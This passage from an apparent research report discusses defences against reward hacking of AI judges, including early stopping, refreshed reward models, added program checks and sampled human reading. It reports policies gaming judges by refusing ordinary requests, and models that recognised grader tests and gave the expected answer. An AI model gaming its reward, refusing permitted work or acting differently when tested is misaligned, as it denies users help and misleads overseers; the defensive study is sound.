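Stopping early is the cheapest remedy, and the curve found by Gao and colleagues suggests that it loses little. But the developer needs a signal other than the training judge's score to know when to stop. Ye and Benton used an expert's scores on fresh outputs. A stronger AI judge isn't a safe substitute, because in the runs with reasoning judges the reference score was still rising when the outputs had become worthless. The score's sudden jump after hundreds of steps of slow growth was a warning sign, but someone still had to read the outputs to find the problem.

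Refreshing the judge with new labels should allow longer training. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing a run into k stages, with a new reward model for each:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, training in k stages is predicted to give 1 + log k times the original gain, or about 1.7 times with two stages and 2.4 times with four. This assumes that every new reward model works as well as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Later experiments by Ye and Benton, who refreshed their judges during training, support the general idea. But new labels can't correct a fault in their source. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the refusals for a new judge, that judge would have learnt to reward them too.

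Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges, but they did not test this. Their results cast some doubt on it, because a strategy learnt against a Qwen judge also worked against gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Both are OpenAI models, so the strategy might have failed against a judge from another company. Still, the earlier finding that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones suggests that adding more judges of the same kind gives limited protection. A different kind of check, such as a simple program, may add more. A program that flagged refusals of ordinary requests would have caught this strategy, and another could check that every figure in a blood-test explanation appears in the patient's record.

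Human checks have the best record, since people reading the outputs are what exposed the strategy. A small sample is enough for a common fault. If a share p of outputs has a fault that the reader can recognise, the chance of finding at least one example in n random outputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who reads 30 outputs has a 96% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 10% of outputs. For a fault that occurs in 1%, a similar chance requires reading about 300. At two minutes per output, the reading takes one hour for the first fault and ten for the second. Anyone can spot a needless refusal, but finding a wrong claim about iron deficiency takes a specialist.

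The results of these checks should stay out of the reward, because training the policy on them would stop them from being an independent test. The outputs should also come from ordinary requests, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a test of whether they followed the grader and chose the answer they thought was expected.
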